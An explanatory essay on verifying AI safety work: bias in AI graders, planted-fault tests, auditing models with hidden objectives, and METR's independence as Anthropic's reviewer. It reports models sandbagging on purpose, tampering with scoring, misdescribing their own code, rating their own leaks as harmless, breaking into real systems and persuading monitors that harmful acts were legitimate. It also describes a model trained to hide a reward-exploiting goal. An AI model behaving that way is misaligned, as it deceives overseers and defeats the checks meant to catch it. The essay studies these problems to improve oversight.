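The main argument for using AI in safety research is that there are too few people to do it. Wen and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic, say they have far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. If agents can take on problems with a clear measure of success, people can spend more time on problems without one. Leike argued in 2022 that checking alignment research is easier than producing it. The April experiment partly supports this, since the researchers spent much less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But the researchers expect agents' ideas to become harder to check if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest training agents to make their work understandable.

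The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, made a similar case in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argued that if AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, safety researchers will probably need its help to keep pace. He distinguished between checking the work and checking the process that produced it. People can check an experiment by repeating it, but an argument about how future systems will behave may be impossible to test in advance, so they would need some reason to trust the model that produced it. Carlsmith therefore wanted to begin with experiments and use what they revealed about AI systems to decide how far to trust those systems with harder questions. This order is sensible, but it works only if people keep checking the early experiments.

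Critics of Anthropic's practice doubt that people are doing enough of this checking now. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. He also thought Anthropic had weak grounds for concluding that the model did not need stricter safeguards. Mowshowitz agreed that there had been too little time for proper tests. He still thought releasing Opus 4.6 was correct, but he worried that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for a more capable successor.

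These positions are closer than they look, because Wen and colleagues also think the hardest part of alignment research will now be designing good evaluations rather than coming up with ideas. The disagreement is largely about whether companies will use the time AI saves them to read the test code and repeat the important results, or to release the next model sooner. Anthropic's staff had Opus 4.6 help with its own evaluations because they were short of time.

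## Whether AI graders favour their own work

Developers who lack time to write tests have even less time to read the results. For its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions. The model's predecessor, Mythos 5, acted as the investigator in these sessions and scored each one on several dozen kinds of behaviour, producing roughly 100,000 scores. If Mythos 5 scores models like itself too leniently, the audit could make its successor look safer than it is.

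### What a grader does

An AI grader reads a transcript of what the tested model wrote and did, along with a rubric that explains what each score means. For example, an agent that has to free space on a full disk might score 10 for asking before it deletes anything, 5 for deleting files and admitting it, and 0 for deleting family photographs and hiding it. The grader writes a short explanation and a score, and the developer averages the scores over many transcripts. In another common format, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

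Any rubric leaves room for judgement. An agent that deletes a folder called "old backups" without asking might deserve a 3 or a 6. A grader that gives related models a 6 and other models a 3 for the same action is biased, even though either score could be defended.

### Better work is not bias

Self-preference bias is a grader's tendency to score its own output higher than equally good work by others. The work must be equally good because a model should prefer its own answers when they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model might always outperform a much weaker rival and be right to prefer its own answers every time. Early studies would have counted that preference as bias.

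Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions, and experts decide that A's answer is better on 70 of them and B's on 30. A then grades the same pairs and picks its own answer 76 times, six more than the experts did. It correctly picks itself on 67 of the 70 questions where its answer was better and misses the other three. It wrongly picks itself on nine of the 30 questions where B's answer was better.

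A may have made the nine mistakes because it grades inaccurately, not because it favours its own work. Suppose a third model, C, is as good as A and should also beat B on 70 questions. When A grades C against B, it wrongly picks C on six of the other 30. A would therefore make about six such mistakes for any model as good as itself, and only the remaining three suggest self-preference. With so few questions, even those three could be due to chance.

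The extra mistakes may also come from ignorance. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and mark it correct, whether the answer is its own or another model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that self-preference causes a disproportionate share of grading failures when the model's own answer is wrong. Ignorance in a grader is as much of a problem for a developer as favouritism, but hiding the author's name will only help with favouritism.

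### Attempts to separate the two

Much of this research follows from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The paper found that three language models could tell their own text from that of other models and people more often than chance, and that they tended to favour their own. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own work, self-preference rose and fell with that ability. This suggested that models favour a text partly because they recognise it as their own.

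*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* objected that many early studies used few models or drew the graders and the models being graded from the same pool. Each grader then compares its own work with that of a different set of rivals. The strongest model's rivals are all weaker, so it will often pick its own work even if it is perfectly fair.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares the grader's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgement that stands in for the answer's true quality. If the grader gives itself an 8 and the gold judgement is 7, the difference is 1. A grader that scores every model generously would also get a positive difference, so researchers still need to look at how it scores other models. The measurement also depends on the accuracy of the gold judgement.

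Good human judgements are expensive, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses AI judges instead to find answers of about equal quality, then checks whether a grader picks its own more or less often than a baseline would predict. The AI judging cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human judges, so a developer could repeat the test for every new model. But if the AI judges share the grader's preferences, they may rate its answers as equal to better ones from other models, and the measurement will not show the bias.

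Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove the influence of writing style by having models judge selections instead of written text, on a task with no correct answer. When the graders did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. When the researchers added labels, graders raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

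On that task, the bias came from what the graders believed about authorship. The result may not apply to essays or long transcripts, which contain many more clues about who wrote them.

### Telling the grader that Claude wrote it

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a similar test that uses labels. A small model produced transcripts of an agent at work, including some in which the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic told graders that either Claude or another leading model had produced the transcript, asked them to score how safely the agent had behaved, and measured how much the score changed with the label. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so a consistent difference had to come from the label.

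Anthropic explained in May that the test has four versions, which differ in whether the instructions remind the grader that it is Claude and whether the grader reasons before scoring. Anthropic repeated the test in at least three later system cards.

| System card | Grader | Extra leniency when told that Claude was the author (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it was Claude |
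| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| April 2026 | An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1, which could be chance |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | None significant |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 |

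These numbers are small and mildly reassuring about the September audit, since Mythos 5 had shown no significant favouritism in June. But the bias has risen and fallen from one model to the next. It was close to zero in Opus 4.6, returned in Opus 4.7, disappeared in Opus 4.8 and came back slightly in Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic can't assume the next model will be fair because the last one was.

A small average shift can also come from large errors in a few scores. A shift of 0.2 could mean that the grader added 0.2 to every score, which would hardly matter, or that it raised one transcript in fifty from 0 to 10.

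The effect of a bias also depends on which models are being compared. If a grader adds the same amount to every Claude model's score, the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 stays the same, but Claude gains an advantage over other companies' models. Anthropic made a comparison of the second kind in June, when it said that Mythos 5 behaved better than models from other developers.

Anthropic chose transcripts from a model that was not among the graders, so that graders would not skew the results by recognising their own work. This made the effect of the label easier to measure, but the test cannot show whether a grader recognises a related model's work without a label, or how a Claude model grades a transcript that sounds like its own.

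The test also misses any blind spot that affects scores under both labels equally. Suppose a grader sees nothing wrong with an agent that gives itself extra permissions, and awards it a 9 whether it thinks the agent is Claude or another developer's model. The grader passes because the two scores match, although both are wrong. A model that deliberately favoured related models might also notice such an obvious label and give equal scores until the test was over.

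### Grading one's own last action

Programmers often ask an agent to write code and then, in the same conversation, ask it whether the code is good. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared this with showing the model the same code in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it. They tested ten models on several kinds of coding and computer work. All ten were more lenient in at least some tests when the conversation implied that they had written the code or taken the action themselves.

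In one test, GPT-5 wrote repairs for faulty programs and rated how likely each repair was to be correct. The researchers ran the repaired programs to find out which repairs worked. When GPT-5 rated its repairs in a new conversation, it would rate a working repair above a failed one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the repair in a follow-up message in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in a single reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for repairs that did not work.

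Some of the changes were much larger. In one setting, a grader was five times as likely to approve insecure code. In a simulation with confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 after it had leaked the documents itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. Average scores usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the researchers attributed the code to that model, another model or nobody. The model graded more leniently when the code appeared in the conversation as its own earlier work. Anthropic's test uses a stated label to identify the author, so a model could pass it and still grade an action it has just taken far too leniently.

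A developer who tests a grader only on other models' work can miss its leniency towards its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded GPT-5's repairs, it told good from bad 99% of the time, even when the researchers presented the repairs as its own earlier work. A developer who saw only that result might assume Sonnet 4 would judge its own repairs equally well. The leniency was usually strongest when a model judged work it had actually produced, so developers need to include the grader's own work in the test.

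Khullar and colleagues compare this bias to the way people defend a decision because they made it. The models were probably not protecting themselves on purpose. Moving the action into a new conversation reduced the bias, but letting the model reason for longer did not reliably help. Developers may still be tempted to run the check in the same conversation, because reusing earlier computation makes it cheaper.

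The tasks were short and simple, and the ten models are older than the best ones now available, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current agents. Follow-up questions can still be useful, since Greenblatt found that agents usually admitted they had not finished a job when he asked them directly. But he was asking for a fact he could check, and a rating of overall quality or risk leaves a model much more room to judge its own work favourably.

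### Different companies, similar mistakes

A developer could avoid some of these problems by using another company's model as the grader. That model did not write any of the earlier work in the conversation and is less likely to recognise the author as a related model, though it may still make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The models tested agreed more often than independent errors would explain. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, which is a reason to use a grader from a different developer with a different design. But the overlap was also larger between more accurate models, so a company that picks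 the most accurate outside grader may get one that shares more errors with the company's own model.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is nearly right, good models will tend to choose it, just as good students would. The overlap is still a problem for a developer who wants a second opinion.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar overlap between language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made confidently, even when run with more effort. A decision model from a second company showed much the same pattern. But the study measured errors against scores from people, who sometimes disagreed with one another or may have followed unwritten conventions, so when several AI graders agree with each other but not with the people, the people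 may occasionally be wrong.

### Mixed panels

Some developers use a panel of AI graders. A majority vote would remove most of the graders' mistakes if those mistakes were independent, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between two graders' errors in a group of ten. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated, and 1 that they always occurred together.

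A correlation of 0.21 has a large effect in a group of graders. A standard formula estimates how many independent graders would provide the same information by dividing the number of graders by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other graders. For the ten graders, this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 0.21 × 9), or about 3.5. A hundred graders with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of them would be equivalent to five.

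Shared errors can change the result of a comparison. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better than another until the researchers allowed for these errors.

The best way to combine the graders' votes depends on which graders share mistakes. If three of the ten are closely related models, a developer can give each of them less weight, but no voting method will remove a mistake that all ten share. Hossain and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure how much the graders' mistakes overlap on a small set of trusted examples, and to use those examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

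### Hiding the author

Hiding the author takes little effort, and it was enough to remove self-preference in the selection task. The flavoured drinks that Rivers's colleague prepared for him relied on the same idea. Hiding the author can also fail in the same way, because a model may recognise its own style, just as Webber could taste the alcohol. A developer could have another model rewrite each answer in a neutral style before grading, but this might remove the faults the grader is supposed to find.

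Hiding an answer's author from an AI grader does not stop the grader from approving errors it shares with the author. A grader that wrongly identifies Sydney as the capital of Australia will accept that answer whoever wrote it.

### Human spot checks

People can check some of an AI grader's scores by reading the transcripts. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts for signs that the new model had deliberately done badly on tests of dangerous skills, and for anything else unusual. A researcher reviewed the 20 transcripts with the most worrying scores and judged that one showed deliberate underperformance. In that transcript, Mythos Preview had found the correct answers to a task and could have submitted a nearly perfect solution, but it chose a worse one that would look less suspicious. Several of the other flagged transcripts showed other misbehaviour,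 such as tampering with the scoring system.

This review checked the transcripts that Sonnet 4.6 flagged but not the ones it passed, much like the later search for misuse in 133 million exchanges. Someone would also have to read some of the 980 passed transcripts to look for missed cases. If a person read 100 of them at random and found no missed cases, the true rate would probably be below 3%. That could still leave nearly 30 among the 980, so spot checks are better at finding common faults than rare ones.

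A researcher who checks an AI grader's verdicts too quickly can also mistake a correct verdict for an error. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative LessWrong post, describes a test of whether a Claude model cheated on programming tasks. The AI graders marked some of its solutions as cheating. After skimming those solutions and reading the model's explanations, peralice concluded that the graders probably had a bug. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code and the graders had been correct. Someone who trusts the explanation in a transcript is relying on the model under test, so a useful spot check has to include the work itself.

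### Questions with known answers

A developer who knows the right answers can test a grader without trusting anyone's explanation. Khullar and colleagues knew that GPT-5 had become too generous because they could run the programs. If a grader misjudges 20 of 200 examples with known answers, its error rate is about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. The same examples show how many mistakes two graders share.

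The examples used to test a grader have to resemble the work it normally grades. They should include the grader's own output, shown to it as in daily use. They should also include hard cases, because a grader may judge obvious cases well and still misunderstand hard ones in the same way as the model it is grading.

Known answers are much easier to find for programs than for behaviour. A computer can check whether a repair works, but no test can settle whether an agent's summary was slightly misleading. For such questions, a developer can ask several people to label each example separately and keep only the examples they agree on. This makes the answer key more reliable but leaves out the borderline cases, where a biased grader has the most freedom to favour its own work.

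## Planted faults and outside reviewers

Cases with known answers can test people as well as AI graders, provided the people don't know which cases are the test. In a planted-fault test, someone secretly inserts a fault or signal to see whether the investigators find it. Robert Wood did something similar when he removed Blondlot's prism in the dark. A century later, physicists searching for gravitational waves agreed in advance to let colleagues secretly insert false signals.

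### The Big Dog

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that spread from violent events, such as two black holes merging. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted them, but by 2010 nobody had detected one directly. The two LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy could sense movements of about a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter. At that scale many things can imitate a signal, and several hundred scientists were hoping to see a real one.

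The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes a test that used data from a run between July 2009 and October 2010. Before analysing the data, the analysts agreed that a few members of the collaboration could secretly add fake signals. There might be one, several or none, and the answer would stay in a sealed envelope until the searches were complete. Because there might be no fake signals, the analysts could not dismiss a promising event as a fake.

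On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared, with the rising "chirp" that two dense objects should produce as they spiral into each other. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. They asked astronomers at several telescopes to look for an afterglow, but none was found. The teams agreed that noise would produce a signal like this about once in 7,000 years, which meant a chance of about one in 5,000 during the run. In a separate search for bursts of any shape, the event was too weak to count as a detection. Nobody could think of a fault that would affect detectors thousands of kilometres apart in the same way at the same moment.

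The scientists wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and a separate committee checked their work. The collaboration's members then voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, in front of 300 people in California and another 100 on video, Jay Marx of LIGO opened the envelope and revealed that the signal, known as the Big Dog, was fake.

The analysts had passed the main test, but two of their conclusions did not match the envelope. They thought that two black holes had merged in the direction of Canis Major, while the fake represented a black hole and a neutron star merging far from there. Within hours they found that the team that made the fake had used old software with an outdated model of the signal, and had reversed the sign of the signal it sent to one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these mistakes, they got the right answers. As with the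 vein in the brain scans from Oulu, the data with the known answer also needed checking.

According to *Big Dig*, an account by a scientist who helped review the measurements, the exercise was also the collaborations' first test, in realistic conditions, of their software for measuring a signal's properties. Slides from LIGO (2017) say the "genius" of the method was that it gave all scientists a reason to doubt what they already believed. They had to remember that a signal could be real or fake, whether they longed for a discovery or suspected a fake and wanted to go to bed.

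The analysts could not learn from one loud fake signal how many faint signals they would miss. Measuring that required many simulated signals, which they also used, though without the same secrecy.

Secret tests can also make people slower to believe a real alarm. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave on 14 September 2015, one scientist immediately concluded that somebody had added a fake signal and forgotten to label it, according to his account in LIGO's *New Territory*. He suspected a colleague, who said he had not done it, and then decided that the secret team must be running a test without warning. An organisation that plants faults therefore needs someone who can quickly and truthfully say when an alarm is not a test.

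### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a planted-fault test they called an auditing game. One group of researchers gave a language model a secret goal, and other groups tried to discover it.

The secret goal was to get high scores from reward models, which are AI systems that rate a language model's answers during training. A reward model can have biases unrelated to quality, and a language model may learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such biases, including one that favored chocolate in recipes, even where it did not belong. They trained the language model on made-up documents that described these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited some of the others, which suggested that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits. They also trained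 it not to reveal the goal.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing how its makers had trained it. Three teams could examine its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the goal.

The successful teams searched the training data and tried unusual prompts to make the model behave oddly. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often recognise, such as one that is active when the text concerns reward models. When the researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it often revealed what it would hide as the assistant.

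The result suggests that access matters, but one team's failure is weak evidence because that team may have been unlucky. The result also can't show how often such investigations succeed, because it comes from only four teams and one model.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country. They used an AI agent as the investigator so they could repeat the search many times with different tools. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, because it did not use them properly or drew the wrong conclusions from their results. The most useful tools had other AI models write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only needed to send the model prompts and read its replies.

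This suggests that a tool's value depends on who is using it. It is consistent with the earlier game, in which the successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model.

Researchers have also tested the systems that monitor AI agents at work. In these tests, a person tries to do what a misbehaving agent might do, to see whether the monitors detect it. METR's *Updates* lists two such tests in 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In the other, which METR reported in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system and also found weaknesses.

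### Are planted faults easier to find?

The teams in the auditing game knew that the model might well be hiding something, so they had good reason to keep searching. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model after three days may reasonably stop.

The method of planting a goal can also leave clues. Marks and colleagues taught the model its goal partly through documents, and an investigator who searched the training data could find them. A goal that arises by accident would probably leave no written description. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to investigate than models that had learned the same behaviour from examples.

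But a planted fault can also be harder to find than a natural one. The researchers trained their models not to disclose their faults, while a natural fault may be obvious to anyone who looks in the right place. The success rate in these games is therefore only a rough guide to what investigators can do, and it probably overstates their ability to find faults that nobody has imagined.

Real incidents can provide a more natural test. In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the agent missed a set of records in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these records in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident,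 from January. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In that model's system card, published in February, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of dangerous goals.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged by the scan. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

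The four incidents worked like planted faults, since Anthropic already knew about them. But a search that missed a quarter of all incidents would still find all four about one time in three. All four had also happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built and wrongly connected to the internet, so a search that could find one would probably find the others, and might still miss an incident of a different kind.

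### What METR made of Anthropic's safety case

Outside reviewers can help before they have read anything. Anthropic found the fourth incident because an outside reviewer was going to read its records. But a reviewer's main job is to judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, as METR did in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment.

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals. It said that the models were probably not very good at doing harm in secret, that the misalignment it knew about would do little damage, and that severe misalignment it had not noticed was very unlikely. It added that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might hide things better and recognise tests more often than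 it believed.

Jurkovic and colleagues, who called the report "far from adequate", attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and much less to the safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement with Anthropic's rating therefore gives little reassurance about future models. A model that is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm becomes less safe as its abilities improve, even if nothing else about it changes.

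*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, gives more of METR's reasons. Anthropic had tested how well its models could hide what they were doing, and used the results to judge whether they could get past its monitors. METR thought this was a poor test, because a model can act openly and persuade the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since done this in real incidents. Some of the incidents also involved unnoticed misalignment confined to particular situations, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. METR thought these incidents cast doubt on that whole part of Anthropic's argument.

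The private version of the report also described earlier cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitors had responded. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were more likely. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the things it had removed from the public version, and have people test the whole monitoring system by attacking it. It also wanted the company to consider that AI could undermine its staff's safety decisions.

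METR called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed any part of the text, but did neither. METR made small changes to the wording in response to the company's comments and improved an experiment's method, but did not change its conclusions.

A veto can affect what readers see even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to make sure it is published. The phrase "far from adequate" does not seem softened, though. If a company does block the harshest reviews and nobody can say so, the published ones will make its safety work look better than it is, just as missing failures distort Weisse's count of self-experiments.

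### New terms for reviewers

Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic announced different terms for later work. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its own assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety evidence, because some of it could help criminals or was commercially sensitive. An outside group could instead study the evidence and publish its conclusions and reasons.

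According to 春夏冬, Anthropic set out three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve it |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | The evaluator can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | The same as at level 2 |

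Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and access to internal systems. They could not see customers' data, confidential legal advice or, in most cases, details of how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic made the final decision on whether a passage fell into a category it could remove. The evaluators could tell the public whether they thought a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

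This is better than a veto, because Anthropic can no longer hide that a critical review exists. But if Anthropic removes important evidence, the reader learns only that METR objected.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had a chance to see how such removals work in practice during its 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It held about 15 interviews for the study. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, appeared on 5 November 2026.

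Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Brinsa, they meant on well-specified tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests.

Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind this figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the removals, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

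The removals are more of a problem because the evidence did not point clearly to one answer, so a reader has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Short news reports left out this uncertainty. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because a detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help its rivals do the same. METR was investigating partly because such progress might be dangerous. Other subjects seem easier to discuss in public. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said that the companies had removed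 nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company let outside evaluators work among its staff. He compared these evaluators to the officials regulators place inside large banks, and named METR as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answered that it was not.

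Gyges's most serious objection was about personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

METR's funding was another concern. METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its work, but it does accept free use of their models, and Gyges pointed out that this is the main thing they sell. Some of its funding was also indirectly linked to Anthropic. METR had received ten million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and that programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders had invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now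 works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspected that the grant-maker had always meant the money for METR, but admitted having no proof.

The last objection was that METR had no power. A bank cannot send its examiners away, but Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR.

Gyges is right that METR is not a regulator, and METR has said much the same about itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an earlier statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". METR described its tests of GPT-4 and an early version of Claude as informal pilots, and said its priority was to develop better ways of testing models. The new arrangement gives METR much more access, but no authority to stop Anthropic from doing anything.

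It is harder to tell whether the ties have made METR too lenient. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in each of the 2026 reviews described here, but that could be either because it was lenient or because the ratings were correct. Its criticisms are better evidence, since a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left them out. METR said that Anthropic had miscounted its staff survey, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, and that its models might already have crossed a threshold the company said they had not.

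Outside reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the people they review without meaning to favour them. METR's staff and Anthropic's safety researchers mix with the same people and may have learned to worry about the same dangers. An honest review by METR could therefore miss a danger that Anthropic had also overlooked, much as Google's employees may have missed the problem with Buzz. Reviewers from another field might notice it, though they would need time to learn how the models work. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of chemical and biological weapons. For one of these reviews, it asked more than 70 questions over two months.

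Anthropic's October policy addressed some of the objections, whether or not Anthropic meant it as a reply. Under the policy, an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on that company financially or operationally. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic eventually wants governments or a fund with several contributors to pay for evaluators. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. Anthropic was also discussing a trial in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own money. METR can probably afford this, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

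An evaluator that is independent of a company can still depend on donations from people who became wealthy working there. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, took no money directly from AI developers in 2025. But its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as personal donations with no conditions attached. Readers can take these donations into account, but the disclosure does not show how much difference they made.

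Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators drew up to define when an evaluation is independent. In December, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment rules overlook recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also pointed out that an evaluator may go easy on a company to make sure it is invited back. Neutral funding would not remove that temptation. Evaluators would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

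### Letting readers judge the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thought much of this debate had the wrong starting point. She wrote that companies could not yet measure how likely they were to lose control of an AI system, and that their claims about this risk were too vague to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that outside groups should act more like scientists than auditors, investigating important questions and publishing as much of the evidence as they could.

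She gave several reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing it privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Outside scientists could contribute if they knew more, and they have less to gain from moving quickly than companies' employees do. Publication would also let other people assess the evaluators. If METR had to explain its methods and show its findings, readers could tell whether it had been thorough, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly reviewers.

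Cotra's example was METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR described its methods but did not publish its code or the instructions it had given its AI tools. Cotra thought a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could.

This answers Gyges well where it works, because readers who can see the evidence don't have to worry much about who METR's friends are. It worked less well six weeks later, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed without most of the best evidence. METR's independence matters a great deal in such cases because readers have little else to rely on.

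A planted-fault test could help when the evidence has to stay secret. Anthropic and METR could agree, as the physicists did, to let a few people hide known problems, or none, in the records METR receives and keep the answer in an envelope. METR could then publish how many it found without revealing anything about Anthropic's models. The test would measure how well METR finds problems, but not whether METR would be willing to publish a real one if it might lose its access by doing so.
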